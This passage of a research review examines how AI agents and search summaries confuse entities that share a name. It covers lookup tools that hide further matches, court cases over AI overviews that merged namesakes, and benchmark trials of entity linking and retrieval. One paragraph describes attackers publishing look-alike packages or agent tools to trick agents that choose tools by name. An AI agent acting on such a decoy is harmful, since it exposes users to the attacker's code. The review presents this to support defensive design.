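Zhao and colleagues also had a Gemini model read the source code of 418 lookup tools. The tools came from agent toolkits, five benchmarks and servers for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools. Of the non-benchmark tools that limit how many results they return, 85 (40%) did not indicate that more records might exist. In 73 of the 85, the underlying service supplied this information, but the tool dropped it. For example, Stripe's *How pagination works* describes a `has_more` property, which shows whether the payment service has more results, but one tool for listing Stripe customers leaves it out.

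Most of these tools would still show both Sophia Silvas, because 79 of the 85 return at least ten records. Only four of the 418 tools clearly return just the first of several matches, and three of those are in benchmarks. The exact flaw in the retail test therefore seems rare in deployed tools, although a common name could easily have more than ten matches. The percentages are rough because the researchers chose the toolkits and servers by hand. One researcher checked 20 tools and agreed with both of the model's labels on 18.

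The protocol does little to prevent the problem. Model Context Protocol's *Pagination* (2026) defines a standard marker for further results, but only for four operations, such as listing the available tools. It doesn't cover the results of a tool call, so developers have to add their own count or flag. However, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) lets a tool request more input from the user before it finishes, which would suit a street check.

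A complete list can become incomplete before the model reads it. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) reports that one deployed agent system truncated 3,827 of 11,189 tool results. Agents may not ask for the missing part. *Agents Don't Paginate* (Petrova, Mazniak and State, 2026) reports no such requests in the logs of coding agents that used one middleware product. By contrast, the newest models in the reservation test always opened the second record after seeing a total. The difference must come from the models, the tasks or the signals, but the logs aren't enough to determine which.

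The wording of a result seems to affect how agents respond to it. In runs analysed in *TurnCost* (2026), coding agents narrowed their search after 76.9% of cut-off results that came with guidance and 44.0% of those that didn't. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) tested wording more directly, using a historical archive whose search tool reported "Found 20 document(s)" when 4,772 matched. In cases like this, three recent models made false claims about the archive's total in 62% of answers. They made no such claims when the text gave the full total and warned that the list was incomplete. The new text also included instructions, so the total may not account for all of the improvement.

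Jeffries also asked models to verify false claims of completeness. The models accepted every claim when they saw only the original text and rejected every claim when they saw the fuller version. This supports the argument that a reviewer can't detect a hidden record from the same incomplete evidence.

Labelling the ID numbers helped much less than giving the total. The archive numbers its documents and scanned pages separately, and almost every document number is also the number of an unrelated scan. When Jeffries asked for a scan number that the search result didn't contain, models still made unsupported claims in 94% of answers, often by giving the document number, even though the text labelled it as one. In the deployed system, an agent had made the same mistake and cited the wrong item. An ID can lead to a wrong-entity error as easily as a name can if the tool accepts numbers from either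 list.

### What the experiments can and can't measure

Zhao and colleagues assigned which lookup result the agent saw, so the search result caused the difference in rates between lookups that counted a second record and lookups that listed it. The rates themselves are less certain because they depend on 16 invented tasks and a one-sentence system prompt. The comparison between one record and two is also slightly uneven because the same reservation did not always come first.

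The retail results measure what happens once there is a namesake, and the researchers put one in every test conversation. To estimate the rate in a real shop, one would need to know how often that happens:

wrong-account changes per request = share of requests with a namesake × chance of a wrong-account change when there is one

If one request in 10,000 involved a namesake, and the agent changed the wrong account in those cases at the original lookup's average rate of 12.9%, there would be about 13 wrong-account changes per million requests. At one request in 100, there would be about 1,300. The experiments don't measure how often requests involve a namesake, and the rate probably varies a lot. Two customers with the same full name and zip code may be rare in a small shop, while an office address book can easily contain three people called Alex.

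## Cases from deployed systems

In public systems, namesakes occur without a researcher adding them. The cases below came to light because people sued over what a search engine displayed about them. Court papers can describe the text and the harm it did in unusual detail, but much of that detail is one side's allegation, and only the Munich case has led to a ruling on the disputed statements.

### Two men called Battle

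Jeffery Battle is a US Air Force veteran. Jeffrey Battle, whose first name has two letters swapped, belonged to the Portland Seven, a group of US citizens who tried to join the Taliban after 9/11. According to Knowing Machines, a research project on AI, the veteran searched for his own name on Microsoft's Bing and found a blurb that mixed the two men's biographies. He sued Microsoft for defamation in 2023, asking for money and the permanent removal of the false information. The dispute went to arbitration, so there is no public ruling on whether the blurb was defamatory.

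If Bing displayed the blurb as Battle describes it, this is a clear case of conflation. The difference in spelling was only a weak clue, because search engines usually tolerate misspellings. That helps people who mistype a name, but it also makes pages about both men more likely to appear together.

### A musician and a criminal record

Ashley MacIsaac is a fiddler from Cape Breton, Nova Scotia. According to Narcity's *Ashley MacIsaac files civil lawsuit against Google*, a First Nation north of Halifax confronted him in December 2025 with an AI overview, a summary that Google generates and often places above its search results. The overview identified him as a sex offender. The First Nation cancelled one of his concerts and later apologised publicly.

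MacIsaac sued Google for $1.5 million in February 2026. He claimed that the overview wrongly described him as being on the national sex offender registry and as having convictions for offences including sexual assault and luring a child over the internet (105.9 The Region, 2026). The suit ended with a notice of discontinuance on July 29, which isn't a finding for either side and doesn't show whether the parties settled.

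The cancelled concert is strong evidence of harm, because an organisation acted on the summary before learning it was wrong. The type of error is less certain. Such specific offences look like another person's record, which would make this conflation, but a model can also invent a list of convictions. Settling the question would require identifying the person with that record and showing that pages about them were used to generate the overview.

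### The Munich publishers

The best-documented case is a judgment issued by a regional court in Munich on 28 May 2026 (LG München I, 2026). The claimants were a publishing house that runs the online shop Verlagshaus24 and a subsidiary that publishes books and magazines under the name GeraMond. They asked the court to stop Google from displaying certain statements about them in AI overviews.

On 20 January 2026, a search for the shop Verlagshaus24 and the German word for "scam" produced an overview that began with "Yes". It described Verlagshaus24 as known for dubious business practices, linked it to subscription traps and to two other companies, including Medienverlag24, and stated that the firm often changed its name. Six days later, the same search produced a different overview, which LG München I reprints. It described Verlagshaus24 as "also known as" Medienverlag24 and listed complaints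 that included unexpected bills for "Premium Gold" packages after phone calls.

The publishers argued that the text included information about other companies. Google replied that it was only displaying third-party information, and that customers had complained about the publishers on review sites and in forums. The court largely sided with the publishers, but its reasons differed by claim.

| Claim in the overviews | What the court relied on | Likely kind of error |
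|---|---|---|
| The publishers are connected with the two other companies | An affidavit denied any connection, and no linked page or Google exhibit showed one | Conflation, or an invented link |
| The shop bills people after phone calls that never took place | The claim evidently came from a law firm's article that wasn't about the publisher | Conflation |
| Customers sign up for paid subscriptions without knowing it | The reviews complained about the service and the handling of subscriptions and orders, not about this | Unclear |
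| The publishers ignore enquiries and don't unlock paid content | Anonymous reviews might contain such complaints, but Google hadn't shown that they were true | Possibly unverified claims about the right company |
| The publishers work with a debt collector | The publishers hadn't shown that this was false, so the court refused to ban it | Unknown |

The last column is an interpretation, because the court didn't need to classify the errors. The court's clearest finding of misattribution concerns the phone calls. Both overviews cited the law firm's article as a source, but the article didn't mention the publishers. The finding on the alleged connection between the companies was slightly different, in that none of the linked pages contained the overview's statement.

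The court made these findings in interim proceedings, where a party only has to make its facts credible, and an affidavit can be enough. It treated the connection as untrue because the publishers had sworn there was none and Google offered no substantial rebuttal. Google had the burden of showing that several other damaging claims were true, so "untrue" there means that Google failed to support them. The court also did not examine how the other companies behave, so the accusations may be false of them as well.

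Merging the companies seems to have led the first overview to also accuse the firm of using several names to make itself harder to identify. The overview listed Medienverlag24 and the other outside company among those names. When a system treats several companies as one, their separate names look like aliases, which can look like evidence of deceit. Google pointed to forum complaints about changes to the publisher's name and web addresses, so the claim may have had some basis apart from the merging. But the court found no linked page that alleged frequent switching among the names in the overview.

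Verlagshaus24 and Medienverlag24 are also different names. The system apparently treated them as versions of one name, as Qwen3-8B did with the names it falsely merged in Chen and Zhang's test. A safeguard that checks only for identical names would miss both this case and that of the two Battles.

### Checking a summary against its sources

German courts normally require a search engine to act only after someone reports an obvious violation, because an operator can't verify every page it links to and the internet would be hard to use without search. LG München I declined to extend this rule to AI overviews. It reasoned that an overview contains new statements composed by Google's own software, and that people can use the internet without overviews.

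The court also thought that Google could check those statements, at least by comparing them with the pages they were based on, which doesn't require contacting the people who wrote the pages. The judges were open to the idea that a duty to check might begin only with a complaint, but the publishers had complained by email and through Google's online form. The court noted that Google hadn't made the comparison even after these complaints, and it refused to limit the duty to obvious violations.

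Such a comparison has to cover the subject of each statement as well as its content. Suppose a checker asks only whether the cited article describes unexpected bills after phone calls. The phone-call claim would probably pass, since the court thought it came from that article. It fails only if the checker also asks whether the article is about Verlagshaus24. (Controlled trials of retrieval have found models blending namesakes from retrieved pages in much the same way.)

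Google argued that users know not to trust AI text blindly and can follow the links. The court answered that an overview reads as a complete statement with no sign that it might be unreliable, and compared its readers to people who see only a newspaper's front page. Following the links might not have helped in this case anyway. The law firm's article was about a different company, but the overview had already suggested that the publisher used several names, so a reader could easily mistake that company's name for another alias.

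On 10 February, after the publishers' lawyers had written to Google, a search still produced a similar overview. Later overviews included an explicit warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company that appeared in similar contexts, so the system could distinguish the companies, at least by then. Google attributed the change to a revision through machine learning, but new web pages or ordinary variation between runs could also explain some of it.

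The court decided that the improvement didn't remove the risk, because the old statements might come back. It ordered Google not to repeat them, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, and declined to limit the order to Germany. Battle's demand for permanent removal raises the same problem, because a system that writes a new summary for each search can repeat a mistake in a way that a deleted web page can't.

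### The appeal and the other German rulings

Google first responded that the decision was "not yet final" and that overviews can occasionally miss context or misread web content, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). The law firm DLA Piper (2026) described the case as on appeal in mid-June. No decision on the appeal seems to have appeared since, so the findings remain provisional.

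Other courts have considered who is responsible for AI-generated text. In *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer*, Forrester (October 2026) counted two German courts that treat AI answers as the platform's own speech, though the count depends on which decisions are included. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno groups the Munich decision with others from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm, and expects the Federal Court of Justice to consider the question on appeal in the Hamm case.

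On 1 June 2026, four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court declined to treat AI search summaries as the operator's own commercial communication, because users understand that the summaries draw on other people's websites (Grünecker, *AI Search Engines Before German Courts*, 2026). That case concerned trademarks and unfair competition, so the two decisions don't directly contradict each other, but the courts took different views of what users believe they are reading.

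The Munich judgment is more useful for studying entity confusion than the rest of these rulings combined. The others mostly concern responsibility, and a court can hold a company responsible for a false statement regardless of what kind of error produced it. Vetrugno describes the Hamburg case as one about a chatbot's fabrication.

### Telling conflation from invention

One way to tell conflation from guessing is to check whether a model's false statement about one company has been published about another. If it has, and the two companies have similar names or appear on the same cited page, conflation is a good explanation. A match doesn't prove conflation, because a model can also guess a real detail, as Claude 3.5 Haiku apparently did when it credited Karpathy with a paper that other people wrote.

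How much a match counts for depends on how distinctive the detail is:

strength of the evidence = chance of the detail if it came from the other entity ÷ chance of the detail if the model invented it

The phrase "hard to reach by phone" scores low because a model could write it about almost any company with unhappy customers. The detail about "Premium Gold" packages billed after a phone call scores much higher because a model is unlikely to invent that combination for a publisher of railway and history books. The overview also cited an article that the court identified as the apparent source.

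Failing to find another entity that matches the false claims is evidence against entity confusion, but it is weaker than the evidence a match would provide for it. The relevant page may be offline, or the model may have learned the information in training. MacIsaac's case is therefore hard to classify from the list of offences alone.

A developer could prevent some invented claims by requiring a source for every statement. But in the Munich case, the system did supply a source for the phone-call claim, and that source was about someone else.

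### Why lawsuits can't give a rate

Lawsuits are not enough to estimate how often public systems confuse entities, because they reveal neither the total number of confused answers nor the number of answers about people or companies with a namesake. People sue when an answer links them to terrorism, sexual offences or fraud. Hardly anyone would sue because an answer gave a namesake's birthplace instead of their own, and many people never see what a search engine displays about them.

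These lawsuits also don't show which part of the system caused the error. In the Munich case, the search stage may have retrieved an article about the wrong company, which the model then summarized accurately. Or the model may have had enough information to distinguish the companies and merged them anyway. The link to the law firm's article suggests that retrieval played a part, but it doesn't prove that the model used that article to write the sentence beside it.

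The wording of the search may have contributed too. Google's autocomplete suggested "scam" to people who typed the shop's name, and the opening of both overviews matched that suggestion. A neutral search might have produced a milder overview, or none. To separate these causes, Google could repeat the search with and without the article, and with and without the word "scam", many times each. Outsiders can't do this properly because they control neither the search index nor the model.

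Courts have little reason to order such tests. The Munich court applied a form of liability that doesn't depend on fault. DLA Piper notes that a 2025 California law bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused harm autonomously, although they can still present evidence about causation and foreseeability. Rules like these may improve victims' chances of redress, but they also let a court decide who is responsible without establishing the technical cause.

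### Agents that chose the wrong target

First-hand public accounts of agents that messaged, edited or deleted the wrong thing because of a shared name are hard to find. In the nearest documented example, Jeffries describes an agent working with a historical archive that cited the wrong item in an answer because document numbers and scan numbers overlapped. No data was lost.

Classifying an incident as a wrong-entity action requires evidence that the user meant a different target from the one the agent acted on, and attributing it to ambiguity also requires evidence that both targets fit the words of the request. A report that an agent deleted an important file isn't enough, because the agent may have identified the file it meant to delete but been wrong about whether it had permission.

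The lack of reports is weak evidence that the error is rare. In the earlier illustration, where one request in 10,000 involves a namesake, a shop that handles 10,000 requests a month should expect one wrong-account change about every eight months. Staff might correct it and assume it was a typing mistake. The customer whose account changed may not know that an agent was involved, and the company has little incentive to report it.

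To publish a useful account, a developer would need the original request, the lookup result the agent received, and a list of the records that matched at the time. If the database held two Alexes and the lookup returned only one, the tool hid the ambiguity from the agent. If the lookup returned both and the agent wrote to one without asking, the agent ignored the ambiguity. The developer could also use this information to replay the task with the second Alex removed and test whether the ambiguity caused the error.

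People can also create name collisions on purpose, for example by publishing a software package or an agent tool under a name that closely resembles a trusted one. An agent that picks tools or packages by name then faces the same problem as one choosing between two Alexes, except that someone has designed the wrong candidate to look right. The attacker's description is poor evidence, so the developer has to tie the trusted name to something the attacker can't copy, such as a verified publisher or a fixed identifier.

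## Trials of entity linking

A system that links "Michael Jordan" to the Berkeley professor's database entry can look up facts about the professor and leave out the basketball player's championships. This works only if the link is correct, and most trials measure the accuracy of the links but not of the answers that depend on them.

### From a name to an identifier

A linker usually works in four steps:

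1. It finds the mentions in a text.
2. It generates candidates for each mention. Pons, Bilalli and Queralt (2025), in *Knowledge Graphs for Enhancing Large Language Models in Entity Disambiguation*, used ten per mention, drawn mainly from counts of which Wikipedia pages people link to when they write that name.
3. It scores each candidate for popularity and for fit with the context.
4. It picks the best candidate or answers "none of these". Some linkers lack the second option.

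Noullet, Ourgani and colleagues (2025), in *AGNUS LLM*, give the example "Mika left his mark on Grand Prix history." The candidates include a singer, a football club and the racing driver Mika Häkkinen. One way to combine popularity and context is to multiply them:

P(entity | name, context) ∝ P(entity | name) × P(context | entity)

The first factor is the prior, the share of the name's uses that refer to that entity. The second is the chance that such a context would appear if the writer meant that entity. The numbers below are invented.

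| Candidate | Prior | Chance of this context | Product | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mika, the singer | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.007 | 10% |
| Mika Häkkinen | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.060 | 87% |
| FC Mika | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 3% |

From the name alone, the singer is the best guess, with a prior 3.5 times the driver's. The context reverses that choice if it fits the driver more than 3.5 times as well as it fits the singer, and here it fits 30 times as well. If the singer's prior were 100 times the driver's, the same context would not be enough.

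The shares add up to 100% only because the calculation assumes that one of the three candidates is right. If the sentence were about a local kart racer who isn't in the database, Häkkinen would still get 87%. To answer "none of these", a linker also needs to test whether the best candidate fits well enough regardless of how the others score, as Babu and Indukuri's gate does with its minimum score.

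### Trained linkers and language models

A trained linker learns from labelled examples how to score candidates. According to Pons and colleagues, the linker ReFinED learned from over 100 million examples in Wikipedia and about 25,000 labelled names in news articles. A general language model can link entities without this training if it is given the text and a numbered list of candidates to choose from.

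Polat, Daza and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Don't Train*, compared the two approaches on ZELDA, a collection of nine English test sets. Their trained linker, VERBALIZED, converts the mention and every database entry into lists of numbers and picks the closest entry. They also had GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, choose from VERBALIZED's 16 closest entries. In another version, the model chose from 16 candidates found by keyword search, which needs no training. The table gives F1 scores, which equal the percentage of correct links if the linker always picks an entity.

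| Test set | Trained linker alone | Keyword search + GPT-5.4-mini | Trained linker's candidates + GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all nine | 82.3 | 86.3 | 88.5 |
| News articles (AIDA) | 88.2 | 89.1 | 92.3 |
| Names with a more famous bearer (ShadowLinks-Shadow) | 66.3 | 74.8 | 83.8 |
| Wikipedia text (WNED-Wiki) | 90.8 | 75.5 | 89.0 |

The trained linker ranked the right entity first for 82% of mentions on average, and had it in its top 16 for 95%. GPT-5.4-mini recovered many of the missed links by choosing from those 16 candidates. The keyword search did well partly because it used a curated dictionary of names and candidates. When the candidates came from Wikipedia's own search, GPT-5.4-mini averaged only 82.2, about the same as the trained linker.

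Trained linkers still do well on text that resembles their training data. Pons and colleagues compared ReFinED, a trained linker, with their own GPT-3.5 method on ten datasets, and expressed the results as a percentage of the best score that the candidate lists allowed. ReFinED scored slightly higher overall, at 82.6% against 81.1%. But on KORE, a set of 50 short and deliberately ambiguous sentences, ReFinED scored 64% and the GPT-3.5 method scored 90%.

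Santini, van Erp and Alam (2026), in *It's All About the Confidence*, combined an existing linker with mid-sized language models and tested the combination on old newspapers. Their best F1 on the English part of one collection was 0.72, against 0.60 for a system trained on historical text, but the trained system did better on Finnish and Swedish newspapers. Haffoudhi, Suchanek and Holzenberger (2026), in *LELA*, also report that a language model without fine-tuning is highly competitive with fine-tuned linkers. An office rarely has thousands of labelled examples showing which Alex people meant, so a method that needs no training is more practical there.

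### Candidate order and memorised tests

The order of a candidate list can change which entity a language model picks, even though it has no bearing on the correct answer. Noullet and colleagues shuffled the candidates for the AIDA news articles ten times. F1 varied by 15.2 points with Qwen2.5-7B (from 57.6 to 72.8), 13.5 points with Llama 3 8B and 11.2 points with Mistral 7B. An agent with this weakness might email a different Alex after someone re-sorts the address book.

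The linker AGNUS removes the effect of candidate order by changing how the model reads the candidate list. Every candidate gets the same range of position numbers, and attention can't carry information from one candidate to another. The model reads the text before and after the list normally. With this change, the score was identical for all ten orders tested and within about a point of the average score without it. The method therefore makes a linker consistent without making it more accurate. It also requires access to the model's internals. A developer using a closed model could instead try several orders and check whether the model's choice changes.

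The 15-point spread probably overstates the problem in ordinary use. For the shuffling test, the researchers selected the candidate that was least surprising given the model's predictions, a crude rule that generally gave low scores. In AGNUS's normal setup, the model writes its choice and software restricts the output to the listed candidates. Without the fix for order, two runs of this setup differed by 3.7 points on average. All the models were small, and Noullet and colleagues did not test whether larger ones vary less.

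With Mistral 7B, the full AGNUS system scored 86.7 on AIDA, 82.3 on KORE 50, 82.4 on MSNBC, 95.5 on ACE04 and 87.5 on AQUAINT. The last three datasets are also mostly news text. ReFinED scored 93.9 on AIDA but 56.7 on KORE 50, the same pattern that Pons and colleagues found.

Models may also have seen the answers to public tests in training. To check this, Noullet and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 replace the names in AIDA with similar ones that fit the context. Under the least-surprising rule, Mistral's score fell from 38.2 on the original to 22.8 on the new version, which they take as support for contamination.

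In its normal setup, however, AGNUS scored 86.7 on the original test and 86.3 on the rewritten one. If it owed much of its score to memorised answers, the score should have fallen further. The new names may also be rarer or fit their sentences less naturally, which could lower a score even without memorisation. This experiment is therefore weak evidence that contamination inflated AGNUS's results, although contamination is a reasonable worry for a public test from 2011.

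Scores depended heavily on how the list identified each candidate. Averaged over six datasets, AGNUS scored 86.9 with Wikipedia-style web addresses, which contain the entity's unique title, and 73.5 with written descriptions. Many of those titles were probably in the models' training data. Contacts in a private address book have no such titles, so scores on Wikipedia entities may overstate how well the same models would link those contacts.

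### Narrowing the list by class

Pons and colleagues had GPT-3.5 eliminate candidates in stages. Their software takes the candidates' classes from YAGO, a public knowledge graph, and finds the most specific class that covers all of them. It then asks the model which subclass the mention belongs to, removes the candidates outside that subclass, and repeats. Once the remaining candidates sit directly under the same class, the model chooses among them using short Wikipedia descriptions. The process took 2.2 rounds on average.

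One test sentence mentions a basketball team and a series of games that begins "this Friday in Phoenix". When GPT-3.5 chose directly from the list, it picked the Phoenix Suns, presumably because the sentence is about basketball. When it first had to classify "Phoenix" as an organisation, a place, a product or a fictional entity, it chose "place" and then linked the mention to the city.

Across the ten datasets, the method reached 81.1% of the attainable score, compared with 75.4% for choosing directly. The class questions account for only part of this improvement, because the direct method also lacked the descriptions. ChatEL, an earlier method that uses descriptions but no classes, reached 79.3% with GPT-4, a stronger model. The new method's result fell to 78.8% when DBpedia, which has 760 classes, replaced YAGO, which has about 819,000.

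The researchers classified all 21 errors that the YAGO version made on two of the smaller datasets:

| Cause | Errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 12 | In "Tiger lost the US Open", it missed that Tiger Woods plays golf, not tennis |
| Ambiguous text | 5 | "The Isle of Wight festival in 1970" could mean the festival or that year's edition |
| The knowledge graph | 3 | A candidate had a missing or wrong class |
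| The answer key | 1 | In "Onassis married Kennedy", the key labelled Onassis as Jacqueline Kennedy Onassis instead of Aristotle |

GPT-4 correctly resolved 8 of the 12 model errors, so current models would probably make few of them. The other nine errors came from the text or the data, so a better model wouldn't remove them. This method is particularly vulnerable to classification errors in the data. For example, DBpedia classifies the chocolate bar Bounty as an architectural structure, so a model that correctly treats it as food can eliminate the right answer.

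### Matching records of people and companies

Banks have to check customers against sanctions lists, where one person may appear under several spellings and several people may share a name. This means comparing two records, which differs slightly from linking a word in a sentence to an entity. In *OpenSanctions Pairs*, Smith, Sesodia and colleagues (2026) released 755,540 labelled pairs of records from 293 sources in 45 jurisdictions.

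One pair is two men called Khalid Mehmood, both on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons. They have different national ID numbers and fathers. OpenSanctions, the organisation behind the database, used a rule-based matcher in production, which gave the pair a match score of 0.98, close to the maximum.

The rules scored an F1 of 91.3, and the best language model, GPT-4o, scored 98.95. These scores understate the difference between them because about 77% of the pairs are matches, so a program that always answered "same" would score 87. A third of the pairs, such as two records of the same person holding the same office, also follow automatically from other matches and are all labeled "same". The error rates below, calculated from the published results, separate false matches from missed matches.

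| Method | Different entities wrongly merged | True matches missed |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based matcher | 62% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 0.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3% | 8% |

The automatic pairs don't affect the rate of wrong merges, because none of them involves two different entities. The rules merge so many records partly because OpenSanctions set a low threshold, preferring to catch every possible match and have analysts review the results. The pairs are also harder than average, since software had already discarded records with nothing in common.

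The prompt required the language models to look for conflicts and to answer "same" if they found none. This suits records with ID numbers and birth dates. But if two records contained only the name Khalid Mehmood and the same country, the models would have to merge them, because the prompt had no option for insufficient evidence. For an agent about to change someone's account, it would be safer to treat the records as different people by default.

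A model that compares only names has the same problem, however accurate it is. *Structure-Guided Entity Resolution* (Chourasia, Kapoor and Patil, 2026) describes a version of Llama 3 8B trained to judge whether two versions of an Indian name belong to the same person. It was right on 99.02% of 50,000 pairs, compared with 85.4% for GPT-4o, and the fantasy sports company Dream11 uses it to verify identities. It usually matches variants such as "SinghKirtan" and "Kirtan Singh", but it is given only the names, so it can't tell two people called Kirtan Singh apart.

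### Where linking fails

Outside popular benchmarks, the referent is often missing from the database. In three of the four historical collections that Santini and colleagues used, 26% to 43% of mentions had no database entry. The standard F1 score on ZELDA and in Pons and colleagues' trial leaves out such mentions, so it doesn't measure how a linker handles them.

Santini and colleagues asked the model whether any candidate matched before asking it to choose one. This improved F1 in all four languages of the newspaper collection, where 43% of mentions had no database entry, but lowered it in all three languages of a collection where only 2% had none. A developer therefore needs to know roughly how often mentions will have no entry before deciding how readily a linker should answer "none of these".

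In Polat and colleagues' trial, the keyword search left the right entity off the candidate list for 9.6% of mentions. GPT-5.4-mini could answer "none of the candidates", but on average it did so in only 45% of these cases and linked the mention to a wrong entity in the rest. About a quarter of its "none" answers were wrong. Better retrieval misses the right entity less often but fills the list with more similar candidates. With the trained linker's candidates, the right entity was missing for only 4.9% of mentions, but the model answered "none" in only 35% of those cases.

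**A model can favor a popular entity over the one that fits the context.** Polat and colleagues found several reports of sports matches in which "England" meant the national football team, but GPT-5.4-mini chose the country even though the team was on the candidate list. In the Phoenix example, the model made the opposite mistake and gave too much weight to the basketball context, so telling a model to rely more on context won't fix every case.

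Some of these errors are more about scope than identity. GPT-5.4-mini linked "Asian Cup" to the general tournament when the text referred to the 1996 edition. *Harnessing Deep LLM Participation for Robust Entity Linking* (2025) lists overly broad and overly narrow answers as two of its four main types of error. Linking to the general tournament may do little harm in a summary, but an agent makes a serious mistake if it cancels a whole series of meetings when the user meant only one.

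**An annotation may be wrong or only look wrong.** *Harnessing Deep LLM Participation* also reports that the KORE answer key links "Stefani" to Lady Gaga, and calls Gwen Stefani clearly more accurate. But Lady Gaga's given name is Stefani, and the sentence lists celebrities by first name ("Justin, Stefani and Kate"), so both the key and the model's answer are defensible. Pons and colleagues note that "Justin" in the same sentence could be Timberlake or Bieber. When only one answer is accepted, a linker gets credit here for a lucky guess and is penalised for pointing out the ambiguity.

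A wrong link does more damage than a missing one, because later steps use it without rechecking it. *Linking Cryptoasset Attribution Tags to Knowledge Graph Entities* (2025) counts the two separately. GPT-4o linked under 1% of the tags to the wrong entity, and most of its errors were missed links. The smaller, locally run models made more wrong links than missed ones. A model can have higher overall accuracy than another and still make more wrong links, as the best local model did compared with GPT-3.5.

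One remedy is to leave an ambiguous link unresolved at first. *Time and Space* (2026), a design for personal assistants, gives the example of a user who calls both their mother and their mother-in-law "mom". If the system had to choose immediately, a wrong link would look the same as a right one in the database, so the design keeps both candidates until two sources agree or the user confirms. An agent can't postpone the choice when it has to query a customer database. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) therefore argues that if several records still match, the agent should pause and ask. Both papers offer design arguments rather than trial results.

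### Does linking reduce false answers?

No published trial appears to compare how many false statements a system makes about entities that share a name with and without an entity linker. The closest trials measure which documents a system retrieves or the overall quality of its answers.

*Enhancing Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Entity Linking for Educational Platforms* (Granata, Poggi and Mongiovì, 2025) tests an entity linker in a system that answers questions about Italian university lectures. The linker scores each candidate entity as 0.9 × fit with context + 0.1 × popularity, and the system favours passages that share linked entities with the question. The system ranked the best passage first for 39 of 69 questions with linking, and for 36 without it. On a larger set of questions about Wikipedia passages, linking lowered the share of questions for which the best passage ranked first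 from 69.3% to 67.2%.

A difference of three questions could easily be chance. Changing the weights from popularity alone to context alone also made no difference to the number of best passages ranked first. If the gain came from telling namesakes apart, ignoring the context should have reduced it. The lectures may have contained few ambiguous names, or the linker may have helped mainly by recognising different names for the same thing.

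*Follow the Entities* (Jeong, Jauhar and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger improvement for agents that search workplace documents. Before receiving any questions, the paper's system collects mentions of people, projects and products. It links each mention to an existing entity, creates a new entity or leaves the mention unresolved. It then writes a page of key facts, with links to their sources, for every entity that appears in at least two documents. On 80 questions that each required several documents, GPT-5.5 answered 74% correctly with these pages and 62% without them.

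Pages organised by document or by folder didn't help consistently, so organising them by entity seems to matter. But the entity pages also summarise facts and guide the agent to related documents, which would help even if no two people shared a name. Comparing these pages with versions that deliberately merge namesakes could isolate the effect of disambiguation.

Two other studies suggest that choosing the right entity affects the final answer. In *DEEPAMBIGQA* (2025), prompting models to clarify the names in a question before answering, without a separate linker, generally increased the share of correct answers they found, especially for ambiguous questions. *Identifying and Resolving Pitfalls of Knowledge-Based VQA Benchmarks* (2026) tested questions about pictures. Adding one distracting entity to the picture, with the question and the database unchanged, sharply reduced answer accuracy.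 This shows that ambiguity can cause errors but doesn't test linking as a remedy.

Babu and Indukuri found that a list of candidate entities didn't reduce wrong-entity actions by agents that could already see all the records. This is the closest result to a trial of entity linking in agents that take actions. A more direct trial would have an agent email one of two people called Alex under three conditions: no linker, a working linker, and a linker that sometimes supplies the wrong identifier. The third condition would show whether the agent ever checks a link before sending the email.

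## Trials of retrieval grounding

Entity linking picks an entity before looking up facts about it. Retrieval-augmented generation usually has no step for picking an entity, so it can produce an answer without determining which person a name refers to.

Suppose someone asks which musical instrument Abe Lincoln plays. Besides the president, there was a trombonist called Abe Lincoln. A typical system works like this:

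1. In advance, software cuts the documents into short passages and converts each into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that reflects its meaning.
2. The software converts the question in the same way and fetches the passages with the most similar embeddings, often between five and twenty.
3. The language model receives the question and the passages and writes an answer, often with citations.

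When a trombonist shares a name with a president, retrieval grounding can fail at every step. Splitting a document into passages may separate "He played the trombone" from the name of the man it describes. The search may return only pages about the president. If it returns pages about both men, the model may combine their details.

### Searches that favour the famous bearer

The trombone question comes from Chen, Gudipati and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Entity Disambiguation and the Role of Popularity in Retrieval-Based NLP*. They generated about 80,000 queries about Wikipedia entities that share a name, each with a clue that fits only one of them. The queries covered both the most-viewed entity with each name and less-viewed ones, because a search that always returned the most-viewed entity would look accurate if it were tested only on those entities.

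One search method, BLINK, ranked the president's page first and the musician's page sixth for the trombone question. The table shows how often four methods ranked a namesake's page above the right one for questions about people.

| Search method | Questions about the most popular bearer | Questions about less popular bearers |
|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF (keyword matching) | 27.9% | 76.1% |
| DPR (embeddings) | 2.6% | 27.0% |
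| BLINK (entity linker) | 4.4% | 27.6% |
| Bootleg (entity linker) | 3.7% | 28.7% |

The clues were sufficient for humans to identify the right page. Seven volunteers chose among three pages for each of about 120 questions and were correct at least 98% of the time. The best search method scored 80% on the questions about people.

Retrieval caused most of the errors. On questions about non-human entities such as films and songs, a model given the right page scored 85.1 for popular entities and 81.8 for less popular ones. When given 20 pages retrieved by DPR instead, it scored 31.3 and 20.4. But this older model copied short answers from the text, so it had little opportunity to combine details from two biographies.

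*Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers* (2021) reports that the dense retriever DPR did well on common entities and much worse on rare ones, while keyword search was less sensitive to rarity. But keyword search did worst on shared names. A rare name helps it find the right page because few pages contain that name, whereas a shared name such as "Abe Lincoln" appears on both men's pages.

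Embedding searches also favour documents that use the same form of a name as the query, according to *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025). A search for "Alex" could therefore rank a file about a different Alex above one that calls the right Alex "A. Chen".

A search can also miss an entity that has no competing namesake. Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *With Argus Eyes*, tested this by searching with the opening paragraph of a related Wikipedia page. For example, they used the page on Romanesque architecture to look for a church in that style among 800 candidates. Contriever, a standard embedding model, placed the target in its top 50 about 11% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. This test is harder than searching for the church by name because the query paragraph may not mention it. Adding background from a reference source to documents about hard-to-find entities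 improved the results of all eight search models tested.

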